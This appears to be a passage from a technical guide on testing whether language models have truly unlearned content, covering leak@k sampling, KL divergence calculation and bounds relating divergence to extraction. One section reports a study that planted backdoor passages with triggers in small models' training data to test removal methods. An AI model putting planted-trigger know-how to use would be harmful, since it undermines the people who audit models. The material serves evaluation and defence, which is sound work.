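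Drawing more samples mostly left the ranking of the methods unchanged, though LoUK leaked less than BLUR-NPO up to k = 64 and more at k = 128. Reisizadeh and colleagues also summarise each curve with two numbers, leak@1 and γ, by fitting leak@k = 1 − (1 − leak@1) × k^(−γ). For LoUK, this formula gives 0.52 at k = 128, but the measured value is 0.602, so extrapolating to larger k would be risky.

On WMDP, the share of questions that the RMU model answered correctly at least once also rose with k. This is weak evidence for multiple-choice questions, because a model that picks one of four letters at random has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight tries. Free-form answers, scored by a judge model, are more informative. On these too, the RMU model leaked when both settings were 1 and hardly at all when both were 0.2. The NPO model's results stayed flat across settings because it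 had stopped answering sensibly. When the researchers added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the NPO model chose it 94% of the time.

### RULE

Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose an unlearning method, Robust Unlearning under Leak@k (RULE), which trains against leaked answers found by sampling. It starts from a model that has already gone through ordinary unlearning. On TOFU, each round samples 20 answers to every forget question and 5 to every retain question. RULE then adds forget answers that entail the true answer to the forget set, adds correct retain answers to the retain set, and continues unlearning. Three rounds take about two hours.

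RULE's near-zero scores on TOFU may overstate how well it unlearns, because the method trained on the same 400 questions as the test and filtered its training answers with the same entailment score. Its retain score, which rose from 0.369 for the base model to 0.397, may also be inflated, because RULE picks retain answers by entailment too. For the news articles, the researchers generated separate training questions, and the gain was much smaller. RULE started from BLUR-NPO there and lowered leak@128 from 0.79 to 0.68. At k = 1 it leaked slightly more than BLUR-NPO, and its retain score fell from 0.24 to 0.20. The two experiments differ in other ways, but we would expect a smaller gain on the news articles if part of the TOFU result came from training on the test questions.

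A leak@128 of 0.041 is also far below the retrained reference's 0.622. A model that never learned an author's genre will still sometimes guess it correctly. If an unlearned model names every common genre except one over 128 tries, the omission could reveal the answer, as a refusal can.

### Average or worst case

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) proposed testing unlearned models on many sampled answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues object that this work averages leakage over single answers, which misses what a user can obtain by asking repeatedly, and that it scores answers by word overlap. However, they also say that the framework estimates variance and probabilistic bounds, so it doesn't look at the average alone.

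Their best evidence against relying on averages comes from splitting the TOFU questions by whether the NPO-unlearned model leaked under greedy decoding. On the 81% of questions where it had not leaked, 10.7% of its sampled answers did. On the other 19%, sampling reduced the leak rate from 100% to 62.4%. These changes nearly cancelled out, so average leakage rose only from 19.0% to 20.5%. A tester who compared the averages would conclude that decoding hardly matters.

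The average is leak@1, so the same samples provide both figures. Leak@1 measures how often people who ask once will see the content, which matters for a chatbot with millions of users. Leak@128 measures whether someone who asks 128 times will see it at all. But an attacker who gets 128 different answers has learned little without a way to recognise the right one. Attackers can check phone and credit card numbers, as Hayes and colleagues point out, but they may not be able to check the birthplace of an obscure author. It would help to report, alongside leak@k, how often the true answer is the most common one among the samples.

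The second dispute is over a training method from the same earlier paper. The method penalizes the entropy of the next-token distribution (how evenly the probability is spread) so that the model's answers vary less. Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that this reduces useful variety without removing the knowledge. In their TOFU results, NPO with the penalty (NPO+ENT) leaked more than plain NPO at every k.

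That comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty. The learning rate listed for NPO+ENT is a tenth of NPO's, so the NPO+ENT model may have unlearned less. Leakage also grew with k at about the same rate for both methods, which suggests that the penalty did little to reduce the variety of the answers.

In principle, lower entropy should act much like a lower temperature, making a forgotten answer rarer if another answer is already more likely, and more common if the forgotten answer is still the most likely one. If training only sharpens the distribution, a user who can raise the temperature can reverse the effect. A tester should therefore try such a model at temperatures above 1 as well as at the intended setting.

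### Dividing the budget

For exact passages, sampling is unnecessary because the tester can compute q from the logits. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025), a tool for privacy audits, lets the tester choose greedy decoding or temperature sampling and returns token-level scores along with the generated text.

For facts, the number of samples should depend on the smallest leak that matters. A 95% chance of finding a leak with q = 0.01 at least once requires about 300 samples per question. The 200 samples used in the leak@k study would miss it 13% of the time. Generating 200 answers to each of 400 TOFU questions took ten minutes with the 1B model, and scoring them by entailment took another thirty. With larger models, generation will take up a larger share of the total time.

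A larger k also magnifies scoring errors. If a judge model wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 64 samples will produce at least one false alarm on 47% of the questions. Before reporting a high leak@k, the tester should read the highest-scoring answers, which are few enough to check by hand.

Extra samples cannot make up for a poor prompt. If q is practically zero for a question, thousands of samples will yield nothing, while an indirect question about the same fact may succeed at once, as Peleg and colleagues' results for RMU suggest. It is probably better to start with a few samples from each kind of prompt, then draw more where the answers are nearly correct. The final test still needs held-out prompts and the same number of samples from the retrained reference.

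## Computing token-level KL divergence

Token-level KL divergence covers every token in the vocabulary, so it also detects changes that never reach the model's output.

### One position, then the average

Let p and q be the next-token distributions of two models after the same preceding text x_<t. The divergence at position t is a sum over every token v in the vocabulary:

KL_t(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v | x_<t) × log[p(v | x_<t) / q(v | x_<t)]

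For a response of T tokens, the average is:

D = (1/T) × Σ_t KL_t(p ‖ q)

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, used this average to measure how much a model changed when they switched off some of its components. Their study isn't about unlearning, but the calculation is the same. They had the original model answer a prompt, fed that answer to both the original and the altered model, and averaged the KL divergence over the answer's tokens, leaving out the prompt. Both models received the same tokens, so the result excludes differences that would build up if each model wrote its own text.

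For an unlearned model, the steps are:

1. Convert the prompt and response into token numbers once, and feed the same numbers to both models. The models must share a tokenizer, because KL compares them token by token. Chat models also need the same template, the fixed text that surrounds each message. Some templates insert the current date, so it is safer to save the token numbers than to rebuild the prompt another day.
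2. Run both models under teacher forcing and take the raw logits, without temperature, top-k or top-p.
3. Convert the logits to 32-bit numbers and apply the log-softmax function, which turns them into log-probabilities for the full vocabulary.
4. Compute KL_t for every token of the response, and mask (leave out) the predictions of prompt tokens.
5. Average the values. Natural logarithms give nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

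An off-by-one error is easy to make in step 4. A model's output at each position predicts the next token, so the prediction for the first response token is at the last prompt position. A mask that removes every prompt position also removes that prediction, which may be the one unlearning changed most.

Two details of `kl_div`, a function in the machine learning library PyTorch, can cause errors. It takes the two distributions in the opposite order from the written formula, and by default it divides by the vocabulary size as well as the number of positions, so with a 50,000-token vocabulary the result is 50,000 times too small. Running the code on a small example with a known answer reveals both errors.

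### Direction

KL divergence isn't symmetric. Suppose that only three tokens are possible, and that the base model gives them probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. After unlearning, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Then:

KL(base ‖ unlearned) = 0.98 × log(0.98/0.50) + 2 × 0.01 × log(0.01/0.25) = 0.595

KL(unlearned ‖ base) = 0.50 × log(0.50/0.98) + 2 × 0.25 × log(0.25/0.01) = 1.273

The most probable token is the same in both models, so greedy decoding gives the same output, although one divergence is more than twice the other.

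KL divergence weights each token by its probability under the model written first. KL(base ‖ unlearned) is therefore large when the unlearned model gives little probability to tokens that were likely under the base model. KL(unlearned ‖ base) is large when the unlearned model gives probability to tokens that had almost none under the base model. The table shows both for several invented changes at a single position, with the other tokens keeping their old proportions. The last column shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is a symmetric alternative.

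| Change after unlearning | KL(base ‖ unlearned) | KL(unlearned ‖ base) | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| True token falls from 0.95 to 0.90 | 0.017 | 0.021 | 0.005 |
| True token falls from 0.98 to 0.50 | 0.595 | 1.273 | 0.177 |
| True token falls from 0.98 to 0.001 | 6.67 | 3.90 | 0.640 |
| True token falls from 0.98 to 0.000001 | 13.44 | 3.91 | 0.644 |
| A nonsense token rises from 10^−9 to 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.151 | 0.003 |

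The two directions of KL divergence give nearly the same value when the model's predictions change only slightly. But when unlearning has suppressed a memorised token, only KL(base ‖ unlearned) shows how far the token's probability fell. KL(unlearned ‖ base) can't rise much above 3.9 nats in this example, because the base model gave other tokens 2% of the probability.

Detecting the nonsense token requires the other direction, KL(unlearned ‖ base). A 1% chance of nonsense at every step would spoil about 87% of 200-token answers, but KL(base ‖ unlearned) is only 0.010. The reverse divergence is fifteen times as large. It therefore makes sense to report both directions on retain text, where the tester is looking for damage. The second direction takes almost no extra work once the tester has both sets of log-probabilities.

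Papers differ in the direction in which they compute KL divergence. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues put the original model first. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) puts the unlearned model first. It considers KL as one of five candidate metrics, of which it recommends extraction strength. KL values from two papers are comparable only if both use the same order.

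### Symmetric KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence

Symmetric KL is either the sum or the average of the two directions. The sum is 1.868 in the three-token example and the average is 0.934, so the tester should state which was used. Symmetric KL suits comparisons in which neither model is the natural starting point, such as two models retrained with different random seeds. However, the combined figure doesn't show whether the unlearned model lost expected tokens or gained strange ones.

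The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each model with the average of the two, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, about 0.693 nats. KL has no upper limit and is infinite if q gives zero probability to a token to which p gives nonzero probability. This happens, for example, when only the probabilities left after top-k or top-p filtering are available. JSD stays finite in such cases and prevents a few extreme positions from dominating an average.

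The upper limit is a drawback for a tester who wants to know how deeply a method has suppressed an answer. In the table, JSD barely distinguishes a true token with a probability of one in a thousand from one with a probability of one in a million. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) derive a related property for training. When a model gives almost no probability to the token it is supposed to learn, the gradient of KL is near its maximum and the gradient of JSD is near zero. They count the small JSD gradient as an advantage because it makes the first steps of unlearning gentler.

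JSD is a reasonable choice for ranking models by their overall similarity to a reference, but KL(base ‖ unlearned) is better for measuring the depth of suppression. Some software returns the square root of JSD, called the Jensen–Shannon distance. In the three-token example, the JSD is 0.177 and the distance is 0.42.

### Which text to use

Token-level KL divergence is computed on the contexts in a chosen text, and the divergence between the same two models can vary widely from text to text. The table describes what divergence from the base model measures on each kind of text.

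| Text | What the divergence measures |
|---|---|
| Forget text | How far the predictions for the unwanted content have moved |
| Retain text | How much the model has changed on content it should keep |
| General text, such as unrelated prose or code | How much the model has changed outside the subject |
| Continuations written by the base model | How far the unlearned model departs from the answers users used to get |
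| Continuations written by the unlearned model | How unusual the new answers are by the base model's standards |

If the tester pools these texts, the larger ones can hide the rest. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, report symmetric KL from a retrained model separately for the forget and retain sets. They worked with image classifiers, but the arithmetic is the same for text. In one experiment, they removed a random 10% of the training images. Further training on the remaining images gave a divergence of 0.03 on the retain set and 2.11 on the forget set, while their own method, RELOAD, gave 0.15 and 1.23. Averaged over all the images, the results would be about 0.24 and 0.26, which makes further training look slightly better even though it left the model much further from the retrained one on the forget set. (Some of the paper's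 KL results look unreliable. On two other datasets, the figures for all eight rival methods are identical, down to the standard deviations.)

Forget text should include wordings that the unlearning method didn't train on. Yang and Yeung's results on new paraphrases suggest that evaluation is harder than Jia and colleagues claim. Jia and colleagues call it trivial when a retrained model exists, since a tester can measure how much the two models' outputs differ. Retain text should also include new wordings, particularly if the method used a KL penalty on retain text during training.

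KL measured on a fixed text also misses errors that build up. If the unlearned model has a 1% chance of writing a nonsense word at each step, the measurement reflects that chance but not what the model would write after the nonsense word. Continuations written by the unlearned model include contexts with such errors. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues chose continuations written by the base model to leave those contexts out.

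For a well-memorised passage, the base model's continuation is often the forget text itself, so the two choices give similar results. The results can differ widely when the base model knows a fact but can phrase it in many ways.

*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) measures divergence on text written by the unlearned model, with the uniform distribution as the reference instead of another model. The unlearned model generates 256 tokens, and the test averages KL(unlearned ‖ uniform) over 32 randomly chosen positions. The score is the absolute difference between this average and log V, where V is the vocabulary size. Since the KL from any distribution to the uniform one equals log V minus the distribution's entropy, the score equals the average entropy of the model's predictions at those positions. The paper sets the threshold for forgetting at 5.0, which is the entropy of an even choice among about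 148 tokens.

Responses classed as forgotten were almost always gibberish, which is what the training aimed for. The score can therefore be used to check that this method took effect. It can't show whether a model has forgotten in the usual sense, because a model that never learned a fact would answer with a fluent guess and have low entropy.

### From tokens to whole answers

Token-level KL has an exact relationship to the KL between two models' distributions over whole answers. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use it to improve estimates of the latter. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities is a sum over tokens:

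log[P(x) / Q(x)] = Σ_t log[p(x_t | x_<t) / q(x_t | x_<t)]

Now suppose that P wrote the answer. Given the text so far, the next token is a draw from p, so the expected value of its log ratio is the token-level KL at that position. Taking the expectation over the earlier text as well gives the chain rule:

KL(P ‖ Q) = E_{x ~ P}[Σ_t KL_t(p ‖ q)]

Summing the token-level values along an answer sampled from P therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the whole-answer divergence. The sum has to include the end-of-answer token. The base model has to generate the answer for KL(base ‖ unlearned), and the unlearned model has to generate it for KL(unlearned ‖ base).

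The forget text is a fixed passage, not a sample from either model, so we can't use the chain rule to convert the average token-level KL divergence on it into a divergence over whole answers. The average still measures how much the models' predictions differ in the contexts from that passage.

Small token-level values can add up to a large difference over a whole answer. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token answer has a total divergence of 10 nats. This means that the unlearned model is, on geometric average, about 22,000 times less likely than the base model to write the exact answer that the base model wrote. The difference may be harmless, since a slight preference for other synonyms at each step could produce it.

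When answers differ in length, the tester also has to choose between averaging within each answer first and averaging over all tokens at once. If a 10-token answer averages 1.0 nat per token and a 190-token answer averages 0.1, the mean of the two averages is 0.55, but the mean over all 200 tokens is 0.145. Averaging within each answer first gives every question equal weight, which is usually what a tester wants when each question covers one fact.

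### Averages can hide the tokens that matter

Suppose unlearning changes the prediction for one token in a 200-token answer by 8 nats and for every other token by 0.01. The average is 0.05 nats, the same as if every prediction had changed by 0.05. But the single large change probably means the model has lost a specific word, such as "gulls" in the sentence about Captain Varga, while a model whose predictions all changed by 0.05 will write much the same text as before.

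The large values often occur at predictable positions. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after shifting their internal activations and found that KL was largest in the first few response tokens, then quickly settled. Unlearning methods that teach a model to refuse might produce a similar pattern, since a refusal usually begins with different words from an answer. The average KL per token would then fall as the tester scores longer responses, even though the model hasn't changed.

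The tester should plot KL by position, starting from the first response token, and note how many texts reach each position. For questions about facts, a second plot can start from the first token that states the fact, because the number of words before it varies between answers.

Upper percentiles also help if they are high enough. In the 200-token example, the 99th percentile is still 0.01 because the one large value occurs at only 0.5% of positions. The 99.9th percentile or the maximum for each text would show it.

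A high KL value can reflect a change in wording or in content. If the base model begins an answer with "She" and the unlearned model begins with "The captain", KL may be high at the first token even though both go on to mention the gulls. Listing the ten positions with the highest KL, along with each model's most probable tokens there, is usually enough to tell which kind of change occurred.

KL values at neighbouring token positions also tend to be correlated, so a confidence interval for the average should come from a bootstrap that resamples whole texts, or whole authors for TOFU, as for extraction rates.

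### Estimating KL from sampled tokens

No one can compute the exact KL between two models' distributions over whole answers, because there are infinitely many possible answers. The usual estimate samples answers from P and averages log[P(x)/Q(x)], which needs only the probabilities that the two models assign to the sampled tokens. This estimate is unbiased, but it has high variance and can be negative, although the true KL never is.

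A popular correction adds Q(x)/P(x) − 1 to each log ratio. This term averages zero, so it doesn't bias the estimate, and it keeps every corrected log ratio at or above zero. But it doesn't always reduce the variance. The next table shows both estimators of KL(base ‖ unlearned) in the three-token example, with a single token sampled from the base model.

| Estimator | Value for the top token (98% of samples) | Value for another token (2%) | Mean | Standard deviation |
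|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log ratio | 0.67 | −3.22 | 0.595 | 0.54 |
| Log ratio with correction | 0.18 | 20.78 | 0.595 | 2.88 |
| Sum over the full vocabulary | 0.595 | 0.595 | 0.595 | 0 |

With the correction, most samples give a value far too low, and a rare one gives a value far too high. A tester who draws 20 tokens has a 67% chance of seeing only the top token, in which case they would report 0.18. Unlearning makes this problem likely on memorised text because it raises the probability of tokens that the base model almost never produces.

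Amini and colleagues propose applying the procedure described above to sampled answers, replacing each token's log ratio with the exact KL over the vocabulary at that position. They prove that this estimate is unbiased and never has a higher variance than the plain log ratio. It also can't be negative, because it is a sum of exact divergences. The extra computation is small compared with running the models.

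Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on two versions of GPT-2, a small language model, before and after training it to write positive film reviews. They used 512 prompts and drew 4,000 continuations for each. The plain log ratio and the full-vocabulary estimate both gave an average KL of 6.76 nats. With one continuation per prompt, their standard deviations were 0.16 and 0.11, so the full-vocabulary estimate needs about half as many samples for the same precision. The corrected log ratio gave 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute the bias to numerical instability, because the ratio Q(x)/P(x) can become enormous for rare continuations.

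Log ratios are still useful when the tester can obtain only the probabilities of the tokens in the text. But they estimate KL only if the text was sampled from the model whose probabilities are in the numerator. On a fixed forget text, the average log ratio is instead the rise in the model's loss.

### When only the most probable tokens are available

Companies that host models often return log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens, such as the top 20. Testers sometimes save only these even when they can run the model themselves, because storing log-probabilities for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens takes about half a megabyte per position. These testers don't need to truncate, because they can run both models on the same batch of text, compute KL immediately, and store one number per position.

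If the full distribution isn't available, the computed KL depends on how the missing tokens are treated. Suppose only the top token in the three-token example is visible, with probability 0.98 under the base model and 0.50 under the unlearned model. The correct value of KL(base ‖ unlearned) is 0.595.

- Leaving out the other tokens gives 0.659, which is too high because the missing terms are negative.
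- Rescaling the visible probabilities to sum to 1 gives zero, since the top token then has a probability of 1 in both models.
- Combining all the missing tokens into one "other" token gives 0.595.

The last method is exact here only because both models divide the remaining probability evenly between the other two tokens. In general, it gives a lower bound:

exact KL = KL with "other" + p_other × KL among the other tokens

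Here p_other is the total probability that the first model in the formula gives to tokens outside the list. On memorised text, the base model may give these tokens only 0.001, so a divergence of 5 nats among them would add 0.005 nats to KL(base ‖ unlearned). The unlearned model may give them 0.3, so the same divergence would add 1.5 nats to KL(unlearned ‖ base). Truncation is therefore less of a problem for KL(base ‖ unlearned) on memorised text.

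Computing KL divergence also requires probabilities from both models for the same list of tokens. If unlearning worked, the base model's top token may be missing from the unlearned model's top 20. The tester then knows only that the token's probability is no higher than the lowest one listed. Using that limit in place of the true probability understates how far the token's probability has fallen, and the error is largest for the models that suppressed the token most.

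### Numerical noise

Rounding can produce a small positive KL divergence between two models that should have none. Language models usually run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with about eight significant binary digits, which rounds logits between 16 and 32 to multiples of 0.125. For small errors, KL is roughly half the variance of the difference between the two models' logits. If rounding affects each model independently, the KL from this rounding is about 0.001 nats at positions where the probability is spread over many tokens. Rounding earlier in the network adds to it.

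Converting the logits to 32-bit numbers afterwards prevents new rounding errors in the sum, but it can't restore the digits already lost. If small differences on retain text matter, the tester should run both models entirely in 32-bit precision, at least on a subset of the texts.

Very small probabilities can round to zero. In float16, another common 16-bit format, the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10^−8, so a token probability of 10^−9 becomes zero and its logarithm becomes minus infinity. Log-softmax avoids this by computing the log-probability directly from the logits. The error can still occur if the tester computes the probabilities first and then takes their logarithms.

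The tester can measure the noise by running the base model twice on the same text, with different batch sizes, and computing the KL divergence between the two runs. Changing the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can change how the sums are rounded. The divergence would be zero in exact arithmetic, so any other value is noise. If the two runs differ by 0.001 nats, a divergence of 0.002 nats between the base and unlearned models on retain text is little evidence that unlearning damaged the model.

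Both models should also run at the same precision. If the base model uses 16-bit weights and the unlearned model uses 4-bit weights, KL measures the effects of compression and unlearning together. A tester evaluating a 4-bit model should compress the base model in the same way before comparing the two.

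## Reading extraction and KL divergence together

After successful unlearning, the extraction rate on the forget set and the KL divergence from the base model on retain text are both low. Either can be high while the other is low, so there are four possible combinations.

| Extraction from the forget set | KL on retain text | Reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The result to hope for, unless the prompts missed what remains | New kinds of prompt, more samples, then a relearning test |
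| Low | High | The model lost other abilities along with the content, or can't write sensibly any more | Read free-form answers and find the retain texts that changed most |
| High | Low | The intervention left the content in place | KL on forget text, to see whether anything changed there |
| High | High | The intervention damaged the model and missed the content | Discard the model and look for errors in the training data, the learning rate and the sign of the loss |

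Calling extraction or retain KL "high" or "low" requires a reference value for each. Extraction is low if it is close to its floor, the score of a model that never saw the text, and retain KL is low if it is close to the KL between the base model and a retrained reference. Without a retrained reference, the tester can compare retain KL with the KL that a harmless change causes, such as storing the base model's weights at slightly lower precision.

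The free-form answers matter for the second row because multiple-choice tests tend to miss this kind of damage, as Fan and colleagues found on WMDP.

All four combinations occur in practice. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, planted altered passages in the training data of small models and compared 17 ways to prevent or remove memorisation. Some passages contained random changes (noise), and others repeated a fixed token after a trigger (a backdoor). The researchers measured how many planted passages greedy decoding reproduced, and the model's perplexity on ordinary test text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so it can stand in for retain KL here, although it misses changes that improve some predictions and worsen others.

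| Planted text and method | Passages extracted | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, no method | 13% | 56.9 |
| Noise, BalancedSubnet | 0% | 57.2 |
| Noise, example-tied dropout | 0% | infinite |
| Backdoor, no method | 100% | 63.2 |
| Backdoor, Hard Concrete | 100% | 63.0 |
| Backdoor, Durable-agg | 100% | 612 |

BalancedSubnet removes weights that are important for the planted passages but not for other text. Hard Concrete switches off neurons, and Durable-agg removes the weights with the largest gradients on the planted passages. Example-tied dropout instead reserves some weights for single examples during the original training and discards them at the end.

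A method can give different combinations of results on different data. Hard Concrete failed to remove the backdoors but removed all the noise passages, at a perplexity of 69.9. BalancedSubnet removed the backdoors too, but perplexity in that test rose from 63.2 to 71.9.

### Why low retain KL doesn't rule out a leak

Retain KL is an average over retain text, so it gives almost no weight to contexts that rarely occur there. If one retain context in a million mentions Captain Varga, a change of 20 nats in those contexts adds only 0.00002 nats to the average. Failing to make a needed change in those contexts would affect the average just as little.

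*Temper-Then-Tilt* (Block, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines separate retain and forget errors for an unlearned model. The retain error is the KL divergence from the ideal retained distribution, averaged over retain text. The forget error is the average absolute difference between the model's probabilities and those of the ideal distribution, weighted towards forget text.

They then study methods that multiply a model's probabilities by a classifier's estimate that the text belongs to the retain set. The retain error grows at most in proportion to the classifier's excess error, δ. They prove an upper bound on the forget error that is proportional to √δ times the peak of the forget distribution, and this peak is very high for text memorised almost word for word. They also construct a case in which the forget error does grow with that peak. A small classifier error can therefore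 let the model leak sharply memorised text while the retain error stays small.

The proofs cover only idealised distributions and this family of methods. Block and colleagues also note that nobody can compute either error exactly for a language model, because both are averages over all possible texts. Still, the argument about rare contexts applies to any method.

### What KL on forget text adds

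KL from the base model on forget text (forget KL) helps explain the extraction result. If extraction is high and forget KL is near zero, the intervention hardly changed the model's predictions on that text, and a stronger setting may work. If extraction and forget KL are both high, the predictions changed but the true tokens still rank first, so a slightly stronger setting may be enough.

Low extraction with high forget KL is consistent with removal, refusal or collapse. KL from a retrained reference helps to tell these apart. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues report this second KL on the forget set alongside five scores based on predicted labels, which don't measure how an image classifier spreads its probability over the wrong labels.

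Low extraction with low forget KL looks contradictory. It can happen under greedy decoding when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose that the base model gives the true token a probability of 0.51 and a rival 0.49, and that unlearning swaps them. Then:

KL(base ‖ unlearned) = 0.51 × ln(0.51/0.49) + 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.51) = 0.0008

The probability of the true token has fallen from 51% to 49%, and the most probable token is now the wrong one. If the model's predictions for the rest of a 50-token passage stay the same, greedy decoding no longer reproduces the whole passage and instead diverges from it at this position. The average KL divergence is still only 0.000016 nats per token, far below the rounding noise of 16-bit arithmetic. A user who samples would hardly notice such a small change in probability.

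Conversely, KL can be very large even when the greedy output stays the same. In the earlier three-token example, the true token's probability fell from 0.98 to 0.50 and the token still ranked first, but the KL was more than 700 times as large. In principle, the probability could spread almost evenly over a 50,000-token vocabulary, with the true token just ahead, and KL at that position would reach about 10.5 nats.

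### A bound that links them

KL divergence limits how far the probability of sampling a passage can fall. Let P be the base model's distribution over whole continuations of a prompt, and Q the unlearned model's. Let a be the probability that a continuation sampled from P starts with the forgotten passage, and b the same probability for Q.

The data-processing inequality states that KL can't increase when we replace each outcome with a coarser description of it. If we record only whether a continuation starts with the passage, two outcomes remain. Their probabilities are a and 1 − a under the base model, and b and 1 − b under the unlearned model. Therefore:

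KL(P ‖ Q) ≥ a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The proof splits the sum that defines KL(P ‖ Q) into two groups, the continuations that start with the passage and the rest. By the log-sum inequality, the sum of P ln(P/Q) within each group is at least the group's total P times ln(total P / total Q). Adding the two groups gives the bound. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) derives the general inequality the same way. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies it to a language model's chance of solving a maths problem, so it is not specific to unlearning.

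To cut a passage's probability from 0.9 to 0.01, the divergence must be at least:

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.99) = 4.05 − 0.23 = 3.82 nats

Over 50 tokens, that is 0.076 nats per token. The table gives the minimum for other changes.

| Probability before | Probability after | Minimum KL, whole continuation | Per token over 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.76 | 0.035 |
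| 0.9 | 0.01 | 3.82 | 0.076 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.036 | 0.0007 |

A perfectly targeted intervention, which lowers the probability of this one passage and keeps all other continuations in their old proportions, produces exactly the minimum KL. Strongly memorised text can't disappear without a visible KL on the same prompts, but weakly memorised text can. In the last row, a passage that took about 69 tries for an even chance of extraction becomes a hundred times less likely, and the KL per token is still within rounding error.

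### Conditions and uses

The bound holds under three conditions:

- Both quantities refer to the same prompts. KL on retain text, or on other questions about the captain, can't replace KL on the prompts that extract the passage.
- The model samples from its full distribution at a temperature of 1. Greedy decoding falls outside the bound, which is why the near-tie could break extraction at almost no KL. For another temperature, the tester has to apply it to both models before computing KL.
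- The KL is the expected sum over continuations that the base model writes, with the base model first in the formula.

For an exact passage, the tester can replace the third condition by summing the token-level KL values along the passage itself, under teacher forcing. This sum is at least as large as the bound because once a continuation departs from the passage, later tokens can't affect whether the model reproduced it, so the proof still works without them. No such substitute exists for a fact that the model could state in many ways, so the tester has to sample continuations from the base model.

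The bound also holds for averages over many prompts. *Lost and Found in Translation* (2026) proves this for a closely related setting, using the fact that the right-hand side is jointly convex in the two probabilities. The tester can insert the average a and the average b, but the resulting bound can be weaker. If one passage's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.01 and another's stays at 0.1, the averages give a minimum of 0.79 nats per prompt, while the two separate bounds average 1.91.

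The bound is most useful as a check on the tester's own work. If a passage's sampling probability seems to have fallen from 0.9 to 0.01, but the KL on the same 50 tokens averages 0.002 nats, at least one number is wrong. The KL code may have divided by the vocabulary size, for example, or a filter outside the model may have blocked the text.

The same inequality can also be used in reverse, to find the lowest b that a given KL allows. If the KL over the whole continuation is 1 nat and the base model reproduced the passage 90% of the time, solving for b shows that the unlearned model must still reproduce it at least 23% of the time. The solution has no closed formula, as *Strengthened Information-theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error* (2019) notes for the corresponding problem of finding an upper bound on a, but a numerical search finds it quickly.

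A large KL guarantees nothing, because the model may have changed only its other continuations.

### Closeness to a model that never saw the text

With a retrained reference, the tester wants a guarantee in the other direction, that a small KL means rare extraction. Putting the unlearned model first and the retrained reference second in the same inequality gives only a loose upper limit on extraction, because ordinary KL is an average, and a moderate average can include an enormous change in one rare continuation. For example, if the retrained reference reproduces a 50-token passage with probability 10^−15, and the unlearned model's KL from it is only 0.1 nats per token, or 5 nats in total, the inequality still allows the unlearned model to reproduce the passage about 16% of the time.

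*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) closes this gap with a stricter measure. It defines a model as near access-free if, on every prompt, its output distribution stays within k bits of that of a "safe" model trained without the protected work. One of its two default measures, the maximum KL divergence, limits the largest log ratio instead of the average. Under this limit, the model can reproduce the work at most 2^k times as often as the safe model does. In the example above, a maximum of 5 nats would keep the probability below about 1.5 × 10^−13. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) combines a capable model with a safe one during text generation, using a similar divergence budget.

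*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can be near access-free and still enable verbatim copying. The limit on divergence applies to each prompt separately, so a user who asks for a work a few words at a time gets the full allowance with every request.

### Comparing methods at equal retention

When one method removes more of the targeted knowledge and another preserves more of the rest, the two measurements don't show which method is better. Wang and colleagues therefore bring all the methods to about the same level of retention and compare only how much of the targeted knowledge each one removes. They call this unlearning with control.

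They use extraction strength (ES), the share of an answer that the model can complete without help, on both sets. ES on the retain set therefore plays the part that KL on retain text would play. The procedure mixes the weights of the two models:

mixed weights = (1 − α) × base weights + α × unlearned weights

With α = 0 the mixed model is the base model, and with α = 1 it is the unlearned model. A binary search finds the largest α that meets the retention target:

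1. Start with α = 0.5 and measure ES on the retain set.
2. If the mixed model keeps at least 90% of the base model's score, move α halfway towards the lowest value known to fail (at first 1). Otherwise, move it halfway towards the highest value known to pass (at first 0).
3. Repeat until α settles, then measure ES on the forget set.

This works because ES changes fairly smoothly with α, and almost always in the same direction. The next table gives the results for Llama-2-7B after unlearning 5% of the TOFU authors. The gradient ascent and NPO versions in the third and fourth rows include a KL term on retain text.

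| Model | Retain ES | Forget ES | Retain ES, mixed | Forget ES, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.828 | 0.774 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0.778 | 0.703 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 0.199 | 0 | 0.721 | 0.095 |
| NPO | 0.499 | 0.089 | 0.721 | 0.110 |
| RMU | 0 | 0 | 0.711 | 0.403 |

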